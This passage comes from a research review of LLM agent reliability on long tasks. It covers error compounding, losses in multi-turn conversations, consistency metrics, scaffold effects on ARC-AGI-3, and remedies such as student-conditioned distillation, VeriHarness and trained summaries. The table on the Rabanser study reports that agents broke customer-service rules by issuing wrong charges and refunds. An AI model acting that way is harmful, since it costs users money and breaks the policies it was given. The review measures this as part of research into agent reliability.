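The best and worst of these agents would score only 1.6 points apart on a benchmark of single steps, yet the best completes 82% of 50-step tasks and the worst completes 36%. The average detection and repair rates in the terminal study by Luo and colleagues would give roughly the middle row, although those rates were for whole solutions rather than single steps.

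Checking can also make things worse. If the agent repairs 30% of its errors but spoils 1% of its correct steps, only 97.6% of steps end up correct, and it completes 30% of 50-step tasks, fewer than if it had never checked. At *p* = 0.98, checking does more harm than good once the agent spoils more than about 0.6% of its correct steps.

Like the ten-step calculation in the previous section, the formula underestimates reliability if errors cluster in the same few tasks, if later steps correct them or if they don't affect the result. But it overestimates reliability if one error makes the next more likely or if the agent becomes less careful as its context fills up, because a success rate measured on isolated steps is then too high for the later part of a long task.

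### Whether errors breed more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula without the repair term and solve it for the length at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*:

*H<sub>s</sub>* = ln *s* / ln *p*

With *s* = 0.5, raising *p* from 98% to 99% doubles this length from about 34 steps to 69. They conclude that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. This is consistent with such benchmarks overstating reliability, because a single-step score near 100% is a poor guide to how long a task the model can finish.

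They then tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt listed common five-letter words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Without reasoning traces, five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models were almost perfect when they only looked up words or only added pairs of numbers, so most of the errors came from keeping track of the total.

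Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was below its starting level, which the researchers attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but they also made more mistakes as errors were added.

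This effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models had thinking switched on. They were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right, and their reasoning traces didn't refer to those answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had made the models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing old traces from the context had helped.

The result may not carry over to agents, though. A model can always recompute its running total because all the words are still in the prompt, but an agent that has deleted the wrong file can't restore it by ignoring its earlier reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled errors feeding on earlier errors. This finding is looser because it includes agents that just kept repeating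 a bad search.

When asked to recheck its total on every turn, Gemma 3 became more accurate at first, but the checks used up its context and its accuracy collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. The fraction of errors a model repairs on a short task may therefore not hold over a long one.

The researchers also measured the longest list of words that each reasoning model could sum in a single turn at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every addition had the same independent chance of success, GPT-5 would have been right on 99.99% of them and Gemini on 99.81%. Only a very large test of single additions would distinguish these two models.

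*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) fitted the formula to nine mostly older models on four artificial tasks. A constant success rate per step fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and some models failed much more suddenly than a constant rate allows. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-step chains but only 13% of the sixteen-step chains, where a constant rate would predict about 76%.

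These numbers may be unreliable. The success rates on this task are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 attempts. Mittal also predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61<sup>8</sup> is about 2%. The higher figure might come from predicting success separately for each model and then averaging the predictions, though the paper describes the calculation as using the mean step reliability. The two methods can give very different results. If half of a group of models never err and the other half succeed on 22% of steps, their average step reliability is 61%, but the half that never err will complete a task of any length.

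The same number of steps can also be harder in one kind of work than in another. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks together. Agents that controlled simulated robots could fail completely once a task needed three actions in a row, while web agents could remain reliable at similar lengths. Step success and repair rates from one domain therefore can't predict results in another.

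### The same question over several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same problems presented either all at once or over several messages. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting and wants 60. In the conversation version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then supplies the facts one message at a time. To test whether the rewording alone hurt performance, the researchers also gave models the reworded pieces as a list in a single message.

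They gave 15 models 600 tasks, including programming, database queries and maths, and ran each version ten times. On average, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance with the list but lost 39% in conversation. They did worse in conversation even though the rules allowed them several attempts, ending the conversation as soon as they gave a right answer.

For each task, the researchers took the 90th percentile of the scores from the ten runs as the model's aptitude and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability. Aptitude fell by 16% in conversation, while unreliability more than doubled, to a gap of about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but their scores varied far more from run to run, which an average would not show.

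Much of the trouble was that models managed uncertainty poorly. They tended to propose a full solution before they had the facts they needed, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on that first attempt. The two reasoning models did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its single-message performance and R1 kept 61%, compared with 62% for GPT-4.1. The reasoning models also wrote longer responses, which tended to contain more assumptions.

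That comparison is between different models, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, tested five model families with thinking on and off. Thinking raised every family's score, by 7.1 to 14.0 points. The gains were smallest on tests of whether a model holds back from acting too early, which fits Laban's account of where the models go wrong. Reasoning can improve a model's performance in a conversation and still leave it well below its performance on a single message.

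Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models misread what the user intends rather than lack ability, and reports that a method aimed at this problem reduced the loss significantly. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved documents. Some lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded as conversational clues, and others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, so the loss isn't inevitable.

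When Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), the simulated user also changes details and switches between tasks, and only the final request counts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. On real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 fell only from 86% to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 86% to 84%.

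Performance dropped more on easy sums than on software repairs, which is odd. All nine models scored between 73.5% and 83.0% on the sums, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. Turning the problems into conversations made some of them ambiguous, which may explain this, and the main comparison has no single-message control like Laban's list. Three models also fell to 0% on the software problems. The researchers report that several agents used up their 100 tool calls per turn, so these zeros probably reflect the limit more than the models' ability to follow a changing request.

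A solution that was right at first may also stop working as the conversation goes on. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks, with changes over eight turns. Depending on the model, behaviour that had worked earlier broke in 40% to 73% of the tasks. For five of the six models, the largest losses came on the second or third turn, and later turns rarely restored what was lost. A benchmark that tested only the first turn would not have detected these regressions.

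### Five runs of the same task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate reliability from average accuracy. They borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are costly, and defined twelve metrics. Their measure of whether an agent gets the same outcome each time is:

*C* = (1/*T*) × sum over tasks *t* of (2*p̂<sub>t</sub>* − 1)²

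Here *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂<sub>t</sub>* is the share of runs in which the agent completes task *t*. Suppose one agent always completes eight tasks out of ten and never completes the other two, while a second agent completes each task in four runs out of five. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second has only a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>) of completing any given task five times in a row.

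The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times and set the models' randomness to zero where they could. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tool calls fail.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, and cost or time | Outcomes often differed between runs. Agents chose similar actions but in varying order. |
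| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording. |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score | Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is | The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. |

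Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score but keep safety separate, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability also improved less than their accuracy.

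Part of that lag may come from the way the researchers measure consistency. An agent that always fails has a perfect consistency of 1. If it improves until it completes each task half the time, its consistency drops to 0. The researchers describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but a model can become more useful and less consistent at once. This may also be one reason small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, though the researchers suggest instead that large models know more ways to solve a task. Low consistency is still a problem for users, since an agent that sometimes issues the right refund needs as much supervision as one that never does.

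Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look worse than they are. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but the researchers dropped 24 because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Without those tasks, agents' accuracy generally rose, and their calibration improved because they no longer lost points for being confident in right answers.

### When a score understates ability

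The scaffold can make a test understate a model's ability far more than a few bad answer keys can. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. It also cost less to run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

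Astra's score depended more on the scaffold than on the reasoning effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard scaffold at maximum effort. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar result that OpenAI had already found with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history.

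So 62.7% understates what Astra can do in a product that preserves its reasoning, while 99.9% would overstate what it can do in one that starts each request with only a few notes. A comparison between models is fair only if both use the same scaffold. TNW reports that a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol used results from different scaffolds.

These results seem to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' suggestion that removing old reasoning protects a model from its mistakes. Old reasoning probably helps when it contains rules the model has worked out for a game, and hurts when it contains errors. In ARC-AGI-3, the game also responds to every action, so a model can find out that one of its rules is wrong.

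Other conditions in deployment can also raise performance above a benchmark score. An agent may be able to run tests that the benchmark didn't offer, or a user may pay for several attempts and choose the best. A score on isolated problems can therefore overstate or understate performance in deployment. It is most likely to overstate reliability on long tasks with no clear feedback, where an early mistake can go unnoticed.

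Developers can also change the conditions after release. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products. In the first, on 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long delays could make the interface seem frozen.

Another change, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", according to the post-mortem quoted on Willison's blog (2026). On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited responses between tool calls to 25 words. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that the instruction measurably reduced coding quality and that Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

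The API, through which other software reaches the models, was unaffected, so testing Claude through it during those weeks would not have revealed the problems Claude Code's users were having. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the three changes also reached different users at different times, so the reported symptoms varied widely. The complaints were about quality in general and can't show whether Claude checked its work less, but they do show that the effort setting and the handling of old reasoning can matter to users even when the model stays the same.

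### A paired test

To measure how much context changes a model's reliability, researchers can give the model the same problems alone and embedded in a longer context, with the same effort setting, tools and token limit. The embedded versions should resemble the intended use, for example by placing the problem after pages of tool output, in the fifth message of a conversation or in the middle of an agent's task. If embedding a problem changes its wording, researchers also need a single-message version with the new wording, like Laban's list. Otherwise they could mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the context. They also need to run each version several times to see whether the model gets worse on average or just less consistent.

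Besides final accuracy and trace length, researchers need to record whether the first candidate answer was right, whether the model detected and repaired its errors and whether it spoiled any right answers. Here is an invented result for 400 problems, with no right answers spoiled:

| Measure | Alone | Embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Average trace length | 12,000 tokens | 7,000 tokens |
| First candidate right | 70% | 66% |
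| Error detection rate | 40% | 25% |
| Repair rate | 50% | 50% |
| Final answer right | 76% | 70% |

The model loses just under 6 points. If its checks had stayed as good as before, its worse first answers alone would have lost it about 3 points. The rest of the loss comes from errors it no longer detects. A fix that only made the model check more carefully would therefore recover less than half the loss.

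Using the same problems in both settings also makes the result more precise. Suppose that, out of 400 problems, a model solves 43 only when they stand alone and 20 only when they are embedded. Its score drops by about 6 points, with a standard error of about 2. With two separate sets of 400 problems, the standard error would be about 3, and a drop of this size could easily be due to chance.

The detection rate is harder to compare because the two settings produce different errors. If the surrounding text causes many careless slips, the model may detect a larger share of its errors because those slips are easier to spot. Researchers can avoid this by placing the same traces, each ending in a wrong first answer, in both settings and letting the model continue. They should do the same with traces that end in a right answer to measure false alarms. The people who label the checks should see only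 the trace, so that they don't know which setting it came from.

Researchers can also vary the number of dependent steps in agents' tasks and compare the results with what the compounding formula predicts from step success and repair rates measured on short tasks. If agents fail long tasks more often than predicted, those rates probably dropped partway through, and grading the steps in order would show where.

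## Prompts, training and context management as remedies

A remedy could make a model appear to check its work again without restoring the effect of checking. Most tests of remedies measure only trace length and final accuracy, and these don't always improve together.

### Asking for more effort

The cheapest remedy is a stronger prompt. Rodionov and colleagues tried several that ask for more careful reasoning and reported results for the best one, which DeepSeek uses for its V4 model. It tells the model to use maximum effort, stress-test its logic and write down every alternative it rejects. Three models attempted the olympiad problems of IMOAnswerBench with this prompt, both alone and after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The table shows how much the Shakespeare text shortened their traces and lowered their accuracy with each prompt:

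| Model | Shortening, usual prompt | Shortening, maximum effort | Accuracy lost, usual prompt | Accuracy lost, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43% | 44% | 6.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32% | 32% | 5.7 points | 2.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51% | 51% | 9.8 points | 12.1 points |

The prompt made Gemma's traces about 15% longer and gpt-oss-120b's about 14% longer, whether or not the Shakespeare was there. The instruction and the added text seem to scale the length separately, so the model still reasons less than it would with the same instruction and a clean prompt. Qwen's traces didn't get longer at all. (gpt-oss-120b already ran at a very high effort setting, which may have left less room for a prompt to add anything.)

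Accuracy after the Shakespeare rose from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma and from 67.8% to 70.5% for Qwen, but fell from 64.0% to 61.8% for gpt-oss-120b. With 400 problems, each change is small enough that it could be due to chance. Qwen's gain is especially hard to attribute to extra checking, because its traces after the Shakespeare were slightly shorter than before. The prompt may have changed how the model used its tokens, but this experiment measured only length and accuracy, and finding out would require labeling the sentences in the traces.

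### Training on padded examples

If models cut their reasoning short because long prompts are unfamiliar, training on long prompts should help. Rodionov and colleagues tested this on the version of Olmo 3 7B that had only learned to imitate long traces. They took 10% of its original training examples and gave each one of four treatments at random. They left the example unchanged, or put a passage of Shakespeare, one unrelated exchange or several unrelated exchanges before it. The added text never exceeded 16,000 tokens. They then trained the model on these examples for two passes and tested it on MATH-500, in two cases with twice as much added text as in training:

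| Added text | Shortening, before training | Shortening, after training | Accuracy lost, before training | Accuracy lost, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns, 16,000 tokens | 33% | 7% | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Earlier turns, 32,000 tokens | 40% | 9% | 5.4 points | 6.3 points |
| Shakespeare, 32,000 tokens | 29% | 2% | 3.1 points | 2.3 points |

The traces returned almost to their normal length, even with more added text than the model had trained on, but the loss of accuracy barely changed. The trained model scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher than the original in all three conditions, but it also scored 1.6 points higher on problems alone (96.1% instead of 94.5%), so much of the improvement could come from additional training in general. Training a second model for equally long on unpadded examples would have shown whether it did.

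This fits the earlier evidence that models learn how long to reason, but restoring the length wasn't enough to restore the accuracy, possibly because of the training method. Imitation training raises the probability of each token in an example trace, so a model can do well by learning to produce a long trace with several checks after any kind of prompt. It isn't rewarded for checks that find errors or penalized for checks that miss them. The example traces also don't contain the particular errors this model makes when its context is long, so it gets no practice at catching them.

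### Training on the agent's own mistakes

Luo and colleagues, whose diagnosis found that terminal agents check nearly everything but miss many errors, designed their training around the agent's own errors. Their method is a form of distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns from the output of a stronger one (the teacher). They call it student-conditioned verification distillation, and it works as follows:

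1. The student works on a terminal task until it has a complete first solution, right or wrong.
2. The teacher, GLM-5.2, takes over in the same terminal, with the student's whole history in its context. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any defect and check again.
3. The task's official tests grade the result, and the researchers discard the trajectory if it fails.
4. They delete the temporary instruction, so that the student learns to check without a reminder.
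5. They train the student to imitate the teacher's steps, and only those.

The loss that training minimises is:

*L*(*θ*) = −E[ sum from *t* = *t<sub>c</sub>* to *T* − 1 of log *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *τ*<sub><*t*</sub>) ]

Here *x* is the task, *τ*<sub><*t*</sub> is the combined trajectory before step *t*, and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the teacher's action at that step. *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability the student assigns to this action. The sum starts at *t<sub>c</sub>*, the point where the first solution is complete. The student's earlier steps stay in the context but aren't included in the sum, so the student has its mistakes as input but isn't trained to repeat them.

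The usual alternative is full-trajectory distillation, in which the teacher does the whole task and the student imitates all of it. The student then learns to check the teacher's solutions, which probably contain different mistakes from its own. Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models with each method on the same 7,400 to 7,600 tasks. They tested them on TerminalBench 2.1 and, in a different scaffold, on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified:

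| Model | Benchmark | Original model | Full-trajectory | Student-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
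| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The student-conditioned method raised success on TerminalBench by 9.74 to 16.85 points. Full-trajectory distillation helped less there, and it made every model worse on SWE-bench Verified, by as much as 25.87 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the student-conditioned method lowered one model's score by 2.20 points and raised the other two by 2.20 and 4.27.

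Luo and colleagues attribute the advantage to the student's own solutions. A simpler possible reason is that the student imitates only the last part of each trajectory, so training disrupts less of its existing ability.

To test the role of the student's solutions, the researchers kept the loss on the teacher's continuation and changed only which model wrote the first solution. Qwen3.5-9B scored 33.3% when it wrote the first solutions itself, about 31.5% to 32% when larger Qwen models did, and 29.2% when the teacher did. The order supports their explanation, but scores varied by several points between runs in some conditions. The comparison also covers only TerminalBench, so it doesn't explain why full-trajectory distillation did so badly on SWE-bench.

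The method improved the agents' first solutions as well as their checking. Luo and colleagues split the final accuracy into the share of correct first solutions and the net gain afterwards. Averaged over the three models, the share of correct first solutions rose by 5.50 points and the later gain grew by 7.24 points. From these averages, we can estimate that the agents' net recovery of wrong first solutions rose from about 24% to 35%. Checking therefore became more effective, although this estimate doesn't separate better detection of errors from better repair.

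The new method beats full-trajectory distillation by an average of 7.1 points. In the same breakdown, about 4.1 of those points come from better first solutions and 3.0 from what happens afterwards. This is surprising because the loss covers only steps taken after a first solution. *First Try Matters* found something similar in maths, where training on traces with more checking mainly improved the first answer. An agent trained on many corrections of its typical mistakes may avoid some of them from the start, but neither study establishes how the training improves first answers.

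On tasks that all versions of a model could solve, the trained agents took 12.0% to 35.6% fewer turns than the original models but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens. The total cost still fell slightly or moderately, because the model has to process its whole history again on each turn.

### Teaching a model when to check

Agents doing research on the web have no compiler or test to show them that they are on the wrong track. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), a report by a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes training for this situation. One model searched the web, and when it repeated searches, went a long stretch without progress or reached an important conclusion, a second model wrote an assessment. The assessment separated established facts from assumptions and proposed what to try next. The developers then removed the second model's prompts and merged its assessments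 into the first model's reasoning, so a model trained on the result starts such reviews itself.

In one example, the agent had to identify an actor's first wife from clues about his films and marriages. After 20 turns, it noted that its evidence matched only some of the clues, changed its searches and found the name ten turns later. A baseline model kept searching broadly, decided the actor was Tom Selleck because it counted a television role as a film role, and gave a wrong answer after 48 turns.

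A line in the system prompt switches the reviews on, so their effect can be tested fairly cleanly in a single model. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, accuracy was 81.0% without the reviews and 85.5% with them. On questions that both modes answered, the reviews also reduced output by about 5.5%, perhaps because they ended fruitless searches sooner.

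This test covered only one benchmark and used one of the specialised models from which Sage-A1.5 was trained, not Sage-A1.5 itself. The line in the prompt might also trigger other behaviours learned from the same training examples, such as better searching. Most of the improvement over the underlying Qwen model, from 61.0% to 81.0%, appeared with the reviews switched off.

### A separate verifier built from the same model

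Developers can hand the checking to a second process instead of improving the agent's own checking habits. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this without a stronger model or further training. Ten copies of an agent attempt the same task. The same model then acts as verifier, with read-only access to all ten attempts and the source files, tools for running checks, and a library of 18 short guides to common errors.

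The verifier works in two separate contexts. In one, it looks for claims on which the attempts differ and tries to settle them with evidence. In the other, it looks for claims that all the attempts share and tries to refute them. In the paper's example, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million and a third gives 120 million, and all three give the amount in dollars. In the first context, the verifier finds that the 100 million came from a draft that the final report replaced. In the second, it finds that the source reports euros. A third context reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and revises it.

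The second context is needed because agreement between attempts is weak evidence that a claim is right. Zhang and colleagues examined claims by Claude Opus 4.8 on one set of professional tasks and found that 34% of the claims shared by all ten attempts were wrong. Of the disputed claims, 74% had a right answer in at least one attempt, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of documents, spreadsheets, code and other office work:

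| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Verifier with file access and revision, but no protocol or guides | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, chosen with the benchmark's own grades | 62.7 | 63.1 |

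VeriHarness gained 6.2 and 6.4 points over a single attempt. Voting over the same ten attempts gained less than a point, so the gain doesn't come from repetition alone. A plain verifier that could open the files and revise the work achieved a little over half of VeriHarness's gain. Choosing the right attempt every time would add about 7 to 9 points to the full system's score (last row).

Errors that all the attempts share are the hardest to remove. The verifier never rejected a correct shared claim, at least on the set of tasks where Zhang and colleagues examined this. But it also upheld wrong ones, and in about 70% of those cases it had checked a correct earlier result and missed the error in a later step. In another experiment, the verifier improved its own guides by studying graded failures. On two benchmarks, it independently added the same rule that a recalculation matching the other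 attempts doesn't count as confirmation. That is good advice for a single model too, since most checks in reasoning traces only confirm the first answer.

Choosing among the ten attempts at a task costs an average of $1.44 with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and revision roughly triples the cost. These figures exclude the cost of producing the attempts. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts cost about $40 on average. The method suits reports and spreadsheets where an error is expensive, but using it to check every step of a long task would cost a lot.

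### Shortening the context

All the remedies so far leave the long context in place. Context management changes the context itself, either by giving a subtask to an agent with an empty context or by replacing old text with a summary. Developers often call the second method compaction.

Limited evidence suggests that fresh contexts help. Letting Sage-A1.5 delegate work to subagents with their own contexts raised its BrowseComp accuracy from 81.7% to 82.8% and its score on a benchmark of research reports from 43.7 to 47.5. The subagents also did additional searches, so the gains may have little to do with fresh contexts. VeriHarness offers a more direct comparison. When Zhang and colleagues ran its two investigations in a single context, the average score fell by 0.8 points for both models.

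Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, show a much larger effect in a small model. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 a list of 64 unrelated multiplications to solve in order. When its reasoning trace was not shortened, the model got 46.9% right overall and fewer than 5% of the last few. They then cut the trace every 2,048 tokens and let the model continue from the question and at most 256 tokens of earlier material. Accuracy rose to 74.0% when they kept the last 256 tokens, and to 82.2% when they used a summary from a model they had trained to write one.

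Only the first answer to each multiplication counted, so a later check couldn't improve the score. The long context must therefore have made the first answers worse or kept the model from reaching them. This fits the suspicion that added text harms other parts of the reasoning as well as late checks, although here the added text was the model's own earlier work.

Cao and Xie trained the summariser without answer keys or a stronger teacher. They stopped a reasoning model after 4,096 tokens, sampled several continuations, and measured how much less likely each token of those continuations became when a summary replaced most of the trace:

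Δ = log *π*(next token | question, summary, recent text) − log *π*(next token | question, full trace)

The summariser scored badly when this difference was strongly negative. Tokens that the model could already predict from the end of the trace had little weight in the score, so that the summariser couldn't score well by copying the end. The reasoning model stayed fixed.

This objective trains the summariser to reproduce the model's behaviour with the full trace, which makes sense only while that behaviour is good. If the full trace already made the model stop too soon, a summary could score well by making it stop just as soon. Cao and Xie avoid this by training on short traces, before the model starts to deteriorate, and then applying the summariser repeatedly to long ones.

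### When the removed text was needed

A developer can remove Shakespeare's plays from the context of an olympiad problem without losing anything the model needs. Earlier multiplications are less clearly safe to remove because, although their working is irrelevant to the next one, the model still has to know which problem comes next. In one run, the untrained summariser restated the current multiplication as if it were the whole task, and the model solved it and stopped. The untrained summariser's summaries listed the finished problems 51.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the trained summariser's.

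In puzzles, more of the history matters. Cao and Xie compared four ways of running a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a budget of 32,000 tokens (not counting those that the summariser wrote):

| Task | Full trace | Opening and recent text only | Untrained summaries | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths | 40.4% | 44.6% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 48.1% | 52.2% | 51.5% | 54.6% |
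| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | 37.5% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| Futoshiki (number grids) | 45.2% | 45.9% | 34.2% | 46.1% |

Any shortening of the trace helped in maths and on the Zebra puzzles. On Futoshiki, untrained summaries lowered accuracy by 11 points, and trained ones brought no clear gain over the full trace. The trained summaries kept only 57% of the relevant items, compared with 33% for the untrained ones. In Sokoban, the model fixes a coordinate system and the positions of the targets early on, and the recent text often doesn't repeat them. Once they are cut, the model can hardly recover them.

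Text is therefore safer to remove when no later step needs it or when the model can get it back. An agent can reopen a file, so it may only need to remember the file's name. It can't easily reconstruct why it rejected an approach, and in Mittal's hidden-chain task an agent that forgot its current link would have lost its place.

A model can check an answer only if it keeps the information needed to do so. If the egg trace shrank to "84 eggs, 15 broken, answer 79", the model could still redo the subtraction. If it shrank to "answer 79", the model would have nothing to check, and the wrong number would look like an established fact. Something similar happened with a rival method that Cao and Xie tested, which makes repeated attempts and carries notes from one to the next. On Futoshiki, the notes sometimes included a false conclusion that the puzzle had no solution, and later attempts repeated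 it. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, the method would have scored 49.9% if it had stopped at its first complete answer, but continuing lowered the score to about 41%. In maths, further attempts raised accuracy from 42.9% to 52.2%.

A good summary for an agent would therefore record the requirements, what the agent has established and how, what it has ruled out, and what it is still unsure of. Sage-A1.5's developers plan a similar approach, in which the agent would condense a stretch of work right after reviewing it and keep the key evidence, rejected hypotheses and open questions.

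### Comparing the remedies

The studies used different models and tasks, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable:

| Remedy | What it targets | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-effort prompt | Short traces | Accuracy after Shakespeare rose about 3 to 4 points in two models and fell 2 in a third | Added text shortened traces by the same share as before |
| Training on padded examples | Short traces | Traces came within 2% to 9% of their normal length | Added text still cost 1.6 to 6.3 points of accuracy |
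| Student-conditioned distillation | Missed and unrepaired errors | 9.74 to 16.85 points on TerminalBench 2.1, with little or no loss on SWE-bench Verified | Needs a stronger teacher and tasks with reliable tests |
| Learned reviews in *Sage-A1.5* | Stalled searches and unsupported conclusions | 4.5 points on BrowseComp from switching them on | One benchmark, and not the final model |
| VeriHarness | Errors that a single attempt doesn't reveal | 6.2 and 6.4 points over one attempt | Tested with ten attempts per task, and errors common to all of them often survive |
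| Fresh contexts | Interference between subtasks | 0.8 points in VeriHarness, 1.1 to 3.8 points in *Sage-A1.5* | The larger gains may come from extra searching |
| Trained summaries | Long, deteriorating traces | 6.1 points in contest maths over the full trace | Small models only, and summaries can drop needed facts or preserve errors |
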